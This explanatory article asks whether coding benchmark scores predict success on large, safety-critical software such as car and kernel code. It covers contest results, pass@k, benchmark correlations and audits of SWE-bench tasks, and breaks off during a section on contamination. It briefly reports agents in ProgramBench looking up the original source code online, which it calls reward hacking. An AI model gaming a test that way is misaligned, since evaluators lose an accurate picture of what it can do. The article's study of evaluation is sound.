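# Do coding benchmark scores predict success on large, safety-critical software?

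## What is being compared: coding tests and long-lived, safety-critical systems

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Researchers and AI companies use benchmarks to compare language models, the AI systems that write text and program code. Scores have risen fast, and models now win programming contests and pass most short coding tests. Engineers also want help with software that runs to millions of lines, stays in use for decades, and in some cases can injure or kill people when it goes wrong. A high benchmark score may not be evidence that a model is competent at that work.

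A winning entry in a programming contest is usually one short file, whereas the Linux kernel had 43.2 million lines in June 2026, according to a count by the blogger sk in *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*. The kernel is the core of the operating system that runs most web servers and every Android phone.

Most of the recent tests run the model as a coding agent, which reads and edits files, runs commands and acts on the results in a loop. The software that gives the model its tools, resource limits and instructions is called the harness. The same model can score differently in two harnesses, so a score measures the model and harness together.

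### Three kinds of coding test

Competitive programming is the oldest of the test formats. Contestants write small programs to solve short, fully specified problems. A judging system runs each program under time and memory limits and scores it with hidden tests, which are automated checks that contestants cannot see while working.

A small coding problem might give the program a limit S and a list of up to 200,000 positive whole numbers, each at most a billion. The program has one second to print the length of the longest unbroken stretch of the list whose sum does not exceed S. For the list 4, 2, 1, 3, 5 and a limit of 6, the answer is 3, because 2 + 1 + 3 = 6 and every stretch of four adds up to more.

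Trying every stretch would give the right answer, but a full-length list has about 20 billion of them, far too many for a second. The better method slides a window along the list. It takes in the next number on the right and, whenever the sum exceeds S, drops numbers from the left until the rest fits. Each number enters once and leaves at most once, so 400,000 steps are enough. In the language Python the whole solution is ten lines:

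```python
n, s = map(int, input().split())
a = list(map(int, input().split()))
left = total = best = 0
for right in range(n):
    total += a[right]
    while total > s:
        total -= a[left]
        left += 1
    best = max(best, right - left + 1)
print(best)
```

The hidden tests check for common mistakes. One might contain only numbers above the limit, so that the answer is 0. Another might have sums above about two billion, too big for the 32-bit integers that a C++ programmer could have used. Nobody reads the winning code or ever has to change it. Problems and solutions also circulate on the web after a contest, which creates a risk of contamination, meaning that a benchmark's problems or solutions are in a model's training data.

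In a repository bug-fix task, the agent receives a copy of an existing project's repository (its files and their history) and a written description of a fault, and it returns a set of edits. SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark of this type, draws on real open-source projects. In practice, a project's maintainers would receive the edits as a pull request, a proposed change that they review and then merge or reject. In the benchmark, automated tests replace this review. They check that the fault is gone and that the change hasn't caused a regression, which is a new fault in something that worked before. The main score is usually the resolve rate, the share of tasks on which every required test passes. This is much stricter than the share of individual tests passed, because an agent that passes 99 out of 100 tests on every task has a resolve rate of zero.

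In the most demanding format, the agent must write a whole program. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a compiled program that it can run but not read, along with the documentation. The agent must write source code of its own design and a build script, and hidden tests then compare the copy's behaviour with the original's. The benchmark blocks internet access because agents that had it often looked up the original source code, a form of reward hacking, which means getting the score by exploiting the test or its environment instead of doing the task.

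Even here, the agent has an advantage that most developers lack. It can run the original program as an oracle, meaning a way to check whether an output is right. A team writing a new braking function has no finished version to compare against.

Coding benchmarks range from contest problems to whole programs. The agent makes more of the decisions in the larger tasks, but in every format the work ends once it is scored. Alex Gu, lead author of an MIT study of AI software engineering, told Brodsky in 2025 that benchmarks rarely include software testing or maintenance, and that most involve writing small, self-contained programs (*AI can write code, but can it beat software engineers?*). Nearly a year later, Yang and colleagues still considered existing benchmarks focused and limited, so they built a broader one.

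### Large, long-lived, safety-critical

These words often appear together, but they name separate properties, and each makes the work harder in its own way.

Software size is usually measured in lines of code. This measure is crude, since a line may hold a subtle calculation or just a closing bracket. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) argues for formal verification, the machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification. It cites a defence of line counting on the grounds that no available measure predicts effort or error rates better.

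Large programs are hard mostly because of the links between their parts. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) maps the software of a single Scania vehicle from 2013 and shows about 1,400 functional elements with some 15,000 communication dependencies, or roughly eleven for every element. Central locking shows how such links arise. *Engineering Automotive Software* (Broy, Krüger and colleagues, 2007) describes a locking system that also adjusts the seats, mirrors and radio to the key in use, locks the car above a certain speed, unlocks it after a crash and flashes the lights. Someone editing the seat code may have no reason to think about crashes, even though the locking system links the two.

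Many of these dependencies are hidden, and the people who have to find them often cannot see the code. Carmakers buy much of their software from suppliers and, according to Broy and colleagues, usually have only a black-box specification for it. IEEE Spectrum's *This Car Runs on Code*, from about 2009, recounts how some Mercedes drivers' seats moved when they pressed a button for the navigation system. By contrast, everything that could affect the ten-line contest program is visible.

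Long-lived software has to keep working while the hardware, software and requirements around it change. Broy and colleagues write that a car model stays in production for seven or eight years and that the manufacturer must provide service and spare parts for at least 15 years after a sale. The processors inside have a life cycle of less than five years, and the software may change several times a year. When a garage replaces one control unit, the car contains both old and new versions, and someone has to make sure they work together. Requirements also change, because customers expect the car to work with phones that did not exist when it was designed.

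Knowledge is also lost when programmers leave, often without anyone else knowing the reasons for their decisions. The Linux kernel is 35 years old, and maintainers are now asking whether some of its decades-old drivers (the code that operates particular pieces of hardware) are worth keeping. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* (2026) reports that AI tools have begun to find defects in these drivers. Maintainers must investigate each defect, whether or not anybody still uses the hardware. One developer proposed deleting nearly 28,000 lines of old networking code. Faults can also remain for years in code that people do use. Linux Pro Magazine's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* (2026) mentions a fix for a regression from 2023 that could leave newly plugged-in devices stuck at a low speed. According to sk, more than 2,000 developers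 had contributed to the previous release alone.

Software is safety-critical if its failure can kill or injure people or cause comparable damage. Manfred Broy, an informatics professor, told IEEE Spectrum that the program controlling a car's air bags has 15 to 40 milliseconds in a collision to determine which bags to fire and in which order. On nearly every day the car is in use, the program only monitors, so the failures that matter are rare but severe.

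Software failures also tend to affect many units at once, because every copy of a program has the same systematic faults. A systematic fault is built into a design or program and, unlike a random hardware failure, appears every time the triggering conditions occur. In November 2008, according to IEEE Spectrum, General Motors recalled 12,662 Cadillacs because a software problem could switch the front passenger's air bag off when it should be on, or on when it should be off. Safety standards therefore grade each function by the harm its failure could cause. The grade is called the integrity level, and a higher level requires stricter development and more evidence.

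Safety-critical code need not be large. People can also disagree about whether it caused an accident long afterwards, whereas the judges of a coding contest know the right answers before it starts. When Toyota drivers reported cars that accelerated on their own, NASA engineers analysed more than 280,000 lines of the company's code, fewer than the 486,000 lines in the open-source video converter FFmpeg. The U.S. Department of Transportation announced in 2011 that there was no electronic cause. *Toyota's killer firmware* (Dunn, 2013) reports that an Oklahoma court nonetheless ruled against Toyota in October 2013 over a fatal crash, in a trial that centred on the engine-control software.

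### How large the systems are, and where the car's 100 million lines come from

The table compares the sizes. The mid-sized tool is Miller, a command-line program for tabular data and one of the 200 programs in ProgramBench. The median length of those programs is 8,635 lines. The game engine, the reusable software beneath a video game, is Unreal Engine. Its maker, Epic Games, gives its size only as "millions of lines".

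| System | Lines | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Contest solution | 10 | The Python program above |
| Miller, an open-source tool | 49,000 | Source code without the outside libraries it uses; Yang and colleagues |
| Unreal Engine, a game engine | Millions | C++ source code; the maker's description, Epic Games |
| Linux kernel 7.2-rc1 | 43.2 million, of which about 32.4 million are code | Counts with several tools, June 2026; sk |
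| A modern car | Around 100 million | An expert's estimate of about 2009; IEEE Spectrum |

Even the careful count in this table includes about 6.35 million lines of the kernel that belong to the driver for AMD graphics hardware, and much of that is generated data. Any one computer uses only a fraction of the kernel's drivers.

The car's figure is much less reliable. It goes back at least to the IEEE Spectrum article, in which Broy, of the Technical University of Munich, said that a recent premium car "probably contains close to 100 million lines of software code". His earlier numbers are far lower. His lecture slides, *Software Engineering* (Broy, 2004), gave up to 10 million lines. The 2007 paper he wrote with Krüger and others gives "tens of millions" of lines and about 100 megabytes of compiled code for a premium car. With 100 million lines, that would be about one byte per line, less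 than most single machine instructions take up.

The 100-million-line figure is also hard to reconcile with estimates of development cost. Broy told IEEE Spectrum that even at $10 a line, which he called a low estimate, a premium car's software represented about a billion dollars of investment. But Broy and colleagues had put the development cost of a car's electrical parts at 300 million euros or more, with one or two thirds of that going to software. Neither calculation is decisive, because cars were changing quickly and carmakers reuse old code in new models without paying for it again. Still, the figure looks several times too high for its date. *Rethinking car software and electronics architecture*, by the consultancy McKinsey, seems to support this, since it gives some vehicles about ten million lines in 2010 and roughly 150 million by 2016.

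The figure of 100 million lines has probably become about right since. *Predicting and Evaluating Software Model Growth in the Automotive Industry* (2017) reports that the software in Volvo's cars grew from 10.9 megabytes in 2006 to 117.5 in 2011 and 917 in 2014. At 917 megabytes, 100 million lines would average about nine bytes each, which is plausible. Vard Antinyan, a software quality expert at Volvo Cars, later put the total at 100 million lines of source code as of 2020, across the roughly 120 control units from which Volvo equips its models. Any one car may contain only part of that code.

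Other sources repeat or raise the 100-million-line figure with less care. Porsche's *When software writes software* compares the car's 100 million lines with 14 million for a Boeing 787, though IEEE Spectrum had earlier put the 787 at about 6.5 million. *New Cars Will Contain 600 Million Lines of Code by 2027* (De Schutter and Serughetti, 2025), written for Synopsys, which sells chip-design and software tools, gives 300 million for today's vehicles.

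Most of these lines have little to do with brakes. A Daimler director reportedly attributed more than 20 million to the radio and navigation system of one Mercedes model. Programmers argued over the total in a 2017 forum thread whose title begins *Does the source code of the software for a high-end car contain*, and several suspected that it includes entire operating systems and automatically generated code. They were anonymous, so their explanation is only plausible. The figure of 100 million is a reasonable order of magnitude for all the software in a present-day car, but it badly overstates the amount that is safety-critical.

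### What it would mean for a score to predict

Predictive validity, a term from psychological testing, is how well a test score predicts performance on the work one cares about. People tend to conflate three claims about the predictive validity of coding benchmarks, and evidence for one may not support the others.

The most modest claim for benchmark scores is that they rank models correctly for real work. In an invented example, three models score 90, 80 and 60 percent on a benchmark, then complete 30, 20 and 5 percent of the changes that a real project needs. The benchmark ranks all three correctly, so a buyer who only wants the best of them can rely on it. The ranking is unreliable when scores bunch together near the top, where a one-point gap may be noise, or when each model ran in a different harness.

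The stronger claim that scores predict the level of success fails badly in the invented example, where the model that scores 90 percent on the test scores 30 percent on the job. Yang and colleagues found a similar gap in May 2026. They tested nine models that ranked high on existing benchmarks, and none fully reproduced any of their 200 programs. They warn that the share of tests passed is useful only for comparing models, because a single failed test can indicate a fundamental flaw.

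Some evaluators express a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the model completes at a stated success rate such as 50% or 80%. Like a benchmark score, a time horizon describes performance on separate tasks. In a long-lived system, each change builds on earlier ones. If errors are independent, a model that gets 99% of changes right has about a 37% chance of getting 100 in a row right.

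The last claim, that scores predict the kinds of failure, may matter more than the other two for safety-critical work. Two agents can get the same score by succeeding on 95 percent of changes, even if one fails with code that doesn't compile, which takes an afternoon to fix, and the other fails with code that passes every test but breaks something in another control unit. A contest program can give wrong answers, run too slowly or use too much memory, and the judge detects these failures immediately. It has no neighbouring systems to disturb or unwritten requirements to misread, so contests have no equivalent of the fault in the recalled Cadillacs, where an air bag could be off with a passenger sitting in front of it.

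## Reading a competitive programming score

AI systems now beat the best human contestants in several leading programming contests. Anyone judging such a result needs to know how many programs the system wrote, how many it could submit and how it found the right one.

### Contest results and the attempts behind them

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) gives each university team of three students one computer and five hours. The 2025 World Finals had 12 problems, and a program earned credit only if it passed every hidden test. OpenAI's system solved all 12, while the best human team solved 11. In a statement that Willison (2025) posted on his blog, OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad said that the system's first answer was correct on 11 problems and that the hardest took nine submissions. GPT-5 and an experimental model both wrote solutions, and could run code but had no internet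 access. The experimental model chose which solutions to submit, so the submission counts don't show how many programs the models wrote and discarded first.

AtCoder, a Japanese contest platform, holds yearly finals in two divisions. The algorithm division sets problems with exact answers, while the heuristic division gives contestants much longer to find the best solution they can to one open-ended optimisation problem. OpenAI came second in the heuristic division in 2025 and won both divisions in 2026. According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), the 2026 heuristic contest lasted two days, and the organisers chose a problem they expected to suit humans. Przemysław Dębiak, who beat OpenAI's model in 2025, guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its 2026 score.

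In the seven-hour algorithm contest, OpenAI's system solved all five problems for the full 8,300 points, and the runner-up scored 4,300. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that the system failed several times on the two hardest problems, one of which took about three hours. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) states that the judge marked solutions during the contest, so the system could find out that an attempt had failed and try again. An OpenAI researcher described the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness for using more computing power during the contest, but did not say how much it used.

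An AI agent can win an optimisation contest without a large budget. An agent from Sakana AI, a Japanese company, beat all 804 human participants in a four-hour AtCoder contest. The run cost about $1,300, mostly for access to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, according to *AI defeats all programmers at international tournament* (Aliyeva, 2026).

*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran et al., 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, gives the fullest published account of the attempts and compute behind a competitive programming score. NVIDIA ran its system on the problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, while the contest was under way. The IOI awards up to 100 points for each of six problems, with partial credit for solving easier versions called subtasks. The system scored 535.4 points, and the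 best human scored 498.27. It kept to the contestants' time limits, internet ban and limit of 50 submissions per problem, though the IOI did not supervise the run. It ran on as many as 760 GPUs, the processors that run most AI models. In five later runs with a simpler procedure, the scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, and the lowest was just below the best human score.

| Contest | System | Result | Attempts and compute |
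|---|---|---|---|
| ICPC World Finals 2025 | OpenAI | 12 of 12 problems | 20 submissions; compute unknown |
| AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058 | Sakana AI | First, ahead of 804 people | About $1,300 |
| AtCoder finals 2026, heuristic | OpenAI | First | Two-day contest; compute unknown |
| AtCoder finals 2026, algorithm | OpenAI | 5 of 5 problems | Several failed attempts; compute unknown |
| IOI 2026, unofficial | NVIDIA | 535.4 of 600 points | Up to 1,800 programs and 50 submissions per problem; up to 760 GPUs |

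Researchers also build benchmarks from past olympiad problems, which lets them compare many models. *LiveOIBench* (Zou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) contains 403 problems from 72 contests. On average, GPT-5 beat about 82 percent of the human contestants, and it fully solved 63 percent of the problems. However, each model had eight tries at every problem, and only the highest-scoring try counted.

Ficek and colleagues report newer single-attempt results, but only for open models. Of these, GLM-5.2 scored highest on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard contest problems, with 83.8 percent. It earned 66.0 percent of the points on the IOI 2025 problems and solved 65.7 percent of the ICPC 2025 problems. Even among contest tests, a score depends heavily on the choice of problems.

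### One attempt or the best of many

The usual measure for repeated attempts is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. If a model makes n attempts and c of them are right, the formula is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k attempts in which every attempt is wrong. A benchmark's pass@k score is the average over its problems.

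Suppose a model tries a problem ten times and gets it right twice. Its pass@1 is 20 percent. The ten attempts can form 252 different sets of five, 56 of which contain only wrong answers. Its pass@5 is therefore 1 − 56/252, or about 78 percent.

The 78 percent applies in a contest because the judge identifies the right program. A user who has five programs and no judge has to choose one, and a random choice is right only 20 percent of the time. Tests help to the extent that they reject wrong programs. If the user's tests reject four of the eight wrong programs in the example, two of the remaining six are right, and a random choice succeeds a third of the time.

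The gap between pass@k and the chance of picking a correct program is widest when the model rarely succeeds. A model with a 1 percent chance of success on each independent attempt has an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts (pass@200). But if 2 of its 200 programs are correct and the user's tests reject half of the wrong ones, about 100 programs remain, and one picked at random has about a 2 percent chance of being correct.

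Good tests are hard to write even for contest problems. In *AetherCode*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) first generated tests automatically and checked them against a large collection of human solutions. These tests rejected 89.9 percent of the wrong solutions, and the team then recruited 67 competitive programmers to write tests to catch the rest.

NVIDIA's results show how much feedback from a contest's judge can raise a model's score. On the IOI 2025 problems, the larger of NVIDIA's two general contest models averaged 304 points with one attempt per problem. It scored 344 when it wrote 200 programs per problem and submitted ten. After four more rounds, each guided by the judge's scores from earlier rounds, it reached 502, well above the gold-medal threshold of 438.3. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports a similar effect for a small open model, which scored 439.28 on the same contest within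 2,000 generated answers and 507.66 within 5,000.

The IOI total also combines the best subtask results from different submissions. One program might earn the points for small inputs and another the points for a special case, even if neither solves the whole problem. An engine controller needs one program that handles every case.

OpenAI's system chose its own submissions for the ICPC problems and was right the first time on 11 of 12, so it can evidently recognise a correct program when the problem is precise. The lack of a judge is therefore less of an obstacle for short, exact tasks than the random-choice figures suggest.

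Extra attempts don't always help. In *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), which uses bug-fix tasks from real repositories, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 36.1 percent of 60 Python tasks on one attempt and 36.7 percent when any of three attempts counted. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success on every task, three attempts would have raised the score to 74 percent, so the model was evidently solving almost the same tasks each time. GPT-5.2 rose from 11.1 to 20.0 percent on 60 Go tasks. Because the gain varies so much, nobody can reliably convert a pass@k score into the pass@1 score that matters to a user without a judge.

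### Why contest skill might carry over

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. *Benchmark scores are well correlated*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, compares 15 benchmarks using rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. If mathematics scores predict coding scores nearly as well as other coding scores do, a single general ability may explain both.

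The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) builds on this idea. It gives each model one ability number and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and it links them with an S-shaped logistic curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. With a slope of 0.2, a model 10 points above the difficulty should score 88 percent, and a model 10 points below it should score 12 percent. Near 0 and 100 percent the curve is almost flat, so large differences in ability barely change the score.

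The curves make it possible to compare models that took different benchmarks. If model P scores 88 percent on an easy benchmark and 12 percent on a hard one, and both benchmarks have a slope of 0.2, the hard one is 20 points more difficult. If model Q took only the hard one and scored 50 percent, its ability is 10 points above P's. Epoch AI fits all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

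The index is useful for tracking general progress, but it is weak evidence that contest skill carries over. It assumes a single ability, and none of the 59 tests listed in Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* is a programming contest, though they include repository and whole-program tasks. One number may also not be enough. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one large common component in the scores, but also a second one. The follow-up project *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single ability with four.

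A more direct argument is that contest training teaches habits programmers need. Ficek and colleagues trained their models partly on examples in which another model improved an earlier solution. During IOI 2026, their system also wrote programs to generate test inputs, checked that the inputs were valid, ran candidate solutions on them and used the results to choose what to submit. Searching for alternatives and testing them is a large part of ordinary debugging.

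The training helped with other contests. Nemotron-3-Nano, the smaller of the two models that NVIDIA trained, rose from 17.6 to 71.6 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro, even though the researchers had excluded that benchmark's problems from the training data. They evaluated only on contests, however, and warn that the findings may not generalise beyond competitive programming. OpenAI's results may be better evidence of general ability, since Rohaninejad said the company had not trained any model specifically for the ICPC.

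### What contests leave untested

A contest gives the model a complete specification, a reliable judge and an empty file to start from. Most software projects provide none of these. Customers leave out requirements, tests miss faults, and new code has to fit with existing code.

Alex Gu and his co-authors described the missing skills in their 2025 analysis of AI software engineering. One is long-term planning, which a contest entry doesn't require. Gu told Brodsky that a model designing a program has to weigh speed, memory use and code quality against each other. He gave the example of designing a new programming language, which requires considering all the ways people will use it.

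Another missing skill is understanding an existing codebase. According to Gu, a model must learn how the parts fit together and what the functions do, then update this understanding as the code changes. Gu also notes that models keep no lasting memory of how a codebase has evolved. A coding agent can partly make up for this by reading the files and their history, but it won't find reasons that nobody wrote down.

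Contests also don't require finding out what the user wants. Gu pointed out that a business website probably needs to be more robust than one made for fun, even if the two requests look alike. His team found that models do best on tasks that resemble their training data, so they tend to do worse with rare programming languages, specialised libraries and old systems with little documentation. Contestants, by contrast, mostly write in C++ or another common language.

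Migdał's *AI for coding is still playing Go, not StarCraft* adds the problem of hidden information. Players of the board game Go can see everything, while players of the video game StarCraft can't see much of the map. When an online service fails, the cause might be an overloaded server, an outage at the cloud provider or something else that the source code doesn't show. This is an opinion piece without measurements, but the comparison fits the car software described earlier, where engineers often cannot see their suppliers' code.

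These arguments show that contests don't measure the skills in question, but a model with a high contest score may still have them. Gu's analysis dates from July 2025, before most of the results in the table above. Only measurements on larger tasks can show how far models have come since then.

### Do contest scores track scores on larger tasks?

There appears to be no sound published study of how well the contest scores of finished models predict their scores on repositories or whole programs. *Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, October 2026) comes closest. It compares ten open models' scores on LiveCodeBench, an easier benchmark related to LiveCodeBench Pro, with their scores on two other tests. The rank correlation was 0.46 with SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of the repository benchmark, and 0.38 with Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work.

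Ten models are too few for a firm conclusion. A standard approximation puts the 95 percent interval for the correlation of 0.46 at roughly −0.2 to 0.8, which includes both no relationship and a strong one. Yu and colleagues also wanted to know which models were worth training as agents, so they took the LiveCodeBench score before that training and the SWE-bench score after it. The models' developers had trained them in different ways, which may have weakened the correlation further.

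Coding tests differed widely in how well their scores tracked those on SWE-bench Verified. HumanEval, which asks for short functions, had a rank correlation of −0.39 with it, while a test of predicting a program's output had one of 0.76. Understanding what code does may therefore be more relevant to repository work than writing short functions, although both figures come from the same ten models. *DevBench* (2026) also found that performance on one kind of coding task can be a weak guide to performance on another. Across 54 combinations of model and programming language, the rank correlations between its six kinds of task ranged from 0.16 to 0.74.

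Epoch AI's correlations are much higher partly because it compared models of very different ability. Its data for one benchmark cover models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Almost any test would rank those two correctly. A buyer usually chooses among a few recent models, and among those the correlation can disappear.

Scores on two tests can correlate strongly across all models but weakly among the best few. Suppose that a model's score on each test is its general ability plus an independent part that reflects special skills and luck. If general ability has a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20 points across all models, and the independent part has one of 5 points, the correlation is 20² / (20² + 5²), or 0.94. Among the best few models, the standard deviation of ability might be only 3 points, while that of the independent part is still 5.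 The correlation between the same two tests is then 3² / (3² + 5²), or 0.26.

The same thing happens in real data. Four models appear both in the contest results of Ficek and colleagues and in the SWE-bench Verified scores that Yu and colleagues used. All of these scores are percentages from fully trained models.

| Model | LiveCodeBench Pro | IOI 2025 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 17.6 | 21.7 | 38.8 |
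| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 72.6 | 45.5 | 70.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 69.5 | 55.3 | 79.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.2 | 56.8 | 80.6 |

Across all four models, the linear correlation between LiveCodeBench Pro and SWE-bench Verified is 0.98. Without Nemotron-3-Nano it falls to 0.31, and a buyer who relied on LiveCodeBench Pro would prefer Nemotron-3-Ultra to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which scores 8 points higher on repository tasks. The IOI scores rank all three models in the same order as SWE-bench Verified, but that would happen by chance one time in six. The harnesses and settings may also have differed between tests.

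Public data would allow a better study. Stanford AIMS's *LiveCodeBench* page has results on 1,055 contest problems for 72 test subjects, though some subjects have only an overall score. The same group's page for ProgramBench, the whole-program test by Yang and colleagues, has results for 12 models. With results for each task, a researcher could compare models with results on both tests, drop problems that every model solves and estimate how much of a small gap between scores is noise. But at most 12 models would appear in both datasets. Even with all 12, a correlation of 0.5 would have a 95 percent confidence interval of about −0.1 to 0.8.

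To get around the shortage of models, researchers could test one model before and after contest training, using the same tasks and harness. Nemotron-3-Nano is a candidate because NVIDIA's contest training raised its LiveCodeBench Pro score by 54 points, and the company plans to release the trained version. If contest skill carries over to repository and whole-program tasks, the trained version should score higher on them too.

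## Checking a score on repository bug fixes

Repository bug fixes involve much of what coding contests leave out, so a score on them should be better evidence about real projects than a contest result, as long as the tests accept good fixes and reject bad ones.

### How a merged change becomes a task

SWE-bench takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Each task begins with an issue (a written report of a fault or missing feature) that someone later resolved with a pull request. The hidden tests come from the same pull request, as OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains.

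Some of these tests, called "fail-to-pass" tests, fail on the old code and pass once the human fix is in place. They check that the agent has solved the issue. The "pass-to-pass" tests pass both before and after the human fix, so they catch regressions. The agent's patch (its set of edits) must pass both types. The tests miss regressions in anything the project never tested.

One good task is to fix a bug in SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. Its function `kernS` crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The issue quotes that input, and the fail-to-pass test checks that `kernS` returns the right expression for it, so any correct fix passes.

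A bad task from the original benchmark concerns scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. In the issue, a user reports that the library ignores an option named `copy` and asks whether they have missed something. The maintainers decided to retire the option, and the hidden test requires a warning in the exact words they settled on while discussing the pull request. An agent would fail if it made the option work, or if it guessed the maintainers' decision but worded the warning differently.

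OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators tried to remove such tasks in 2024. They had 93 Python developers review 1,699 tasks, with three developers on each, and discarded a task if any of the three reported a serious problem. This eliminated 68.3 percent. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining tasks.

A Verified score largely measures short repairs to two Python projects. The developers estimated that 196 of the 500 tasks would take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes and that only 45 would take more than an hour. Willison counted 231 tasks from Django, a framework for building websites, and 75 from SymPy.

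### From 2 percent to 96 percent

When Jimenez, Yang and colleagues published SWE-bench in October 2023, the best model they tested, Claude 2, resolved 1.96 percent of the issues. By August 2024, the leading agents resolved 20 percent. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* put the best score on SWE-bench Verified at 80.9 percent, up from 74.9 percent six months earlier.

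Scores then jumped again. *Claude Fable 5* (2026), by the model evaluation company Vals AI, reported 95.0 percent in June. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported 96.0 percent in July, averaged over five trials. Newer models may have scored higher.

| Date | Model | Benchmark | Resolve rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Claude 2 | SWE-bench | 1.96 |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | SWE-bench | 16 |
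| August 2024 | GPT-4o | SWE-bench Verified | 33.2 |
| February 2026 | Best reported | SWE-bench Verified | 80.9 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | SWE-bench Verified | 95.0 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | SWE-bench Verified | 96.0 |

Part of this rise comes from changes to the test. GPT-4o's score doubled in August 2024 because OpenAI ran it on a cleaner and somewhat easier set of tasks. The harness also affects scores. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset, GPT-4 scored 2.7 percent with an early harness and 28.3 percent with a later one. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that a major upgrade of its own harness in February 2026 raised scores significantly. But changes of tasks or harness on this scale could not account for most of the climb from 2 to 96 percent.

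Small differences between the top scores are less reliable, because the difference between 95 and 96 percent on 500 tasks is five tasks. Vals AI also let Claude Opus 4.8 take over whenever Fable 5 refused a request, although it says this mainly affected other benchmarks.

### Two audits of the tests

OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026, after auditing the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. OpenAI concluded that flaws in the tests or description made 59.4 percent of these tasks extremely difficult or impossible, even for a very capable programmer.

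The most common flaw, found in 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, was a test that required one particular implementation. One task is to make Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, read type hints when it draws diagrams of a program. The hidden tests import a function named `get_annotation`, but that name doesn't appear in the task description. If a correct solution gives the function another name, the test file crashes before any test can run.

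In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. For example, a SymPy pull request fixed three issues, but the task describes only one. Models often fixed that issue but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1 percent had assorted problems.

These percentages correspond to 49, 26 and 7 tasks, a total of 82, or 16.4 percent of the 500 tasks in Verified. The true number may be higher because the engineers did not review the other 362. A model that failed these 82 flawed tasks and passed the rest would score 418 out of 500, or 83.6 percent.

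A model that scores 95 percent fails 25 of the 500 tasks. Even if all 25 are among the 82 flawed tasks, whose tests reject some correct solutions, the model has passed 57 of those 82, or 70 percent. At 96 percent, it has passed at least 62. So the latest models must be passing most of the flawed tasks.

The flaws barely weaken the claim that these models can do the other tasks. Even if a model with a 95 percent score passed all 82 flawed tasks, it would have failed only 25 of the 418 others, a pass rate of 94 percent. It is harder to explain how the model passed the flawed tasks.

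OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. According to the Center for AI Safety's page *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the data company Scale AI built this harder benchmark, and its public set has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. The best score on the public set rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI then audited Pro as well and withdrew its recommendation in July 2026.

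OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the second audit. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of those tasks broken, and a separate group of engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of all 731 tasks are broken. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag.

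Here "broken" also covers tests that are too lax, unlike in the first audit. The engineers chose lax tests as the most common problem for 9.4 percent of the benchmark, and the researchers and agents did so for 4.1 percent. An incomplete fix can pass a lax test, so broken tasks can raise or lower a Pro score.

A score of 80.3 percent means the model passed 587 of the 731 tasks. If the engineers are right that 249 tasks are broken, 482 sound ones remain. The model may have passed all 482, or as few as 338 if it also passed every broken task. Its success rate on sound tasks could therefore be anywhere from 70 to 100 percent.

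### How models pass tests that reject correct work

OpenAI's explanation is contamination. The SWE-bench projects and their fixes are public. To look for memorised answers, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each Verified task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix from a fragment of the issue, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from another fix word for word. Gemini 3 Flash Preview recalled details of a task's description and fix from its ID alone.

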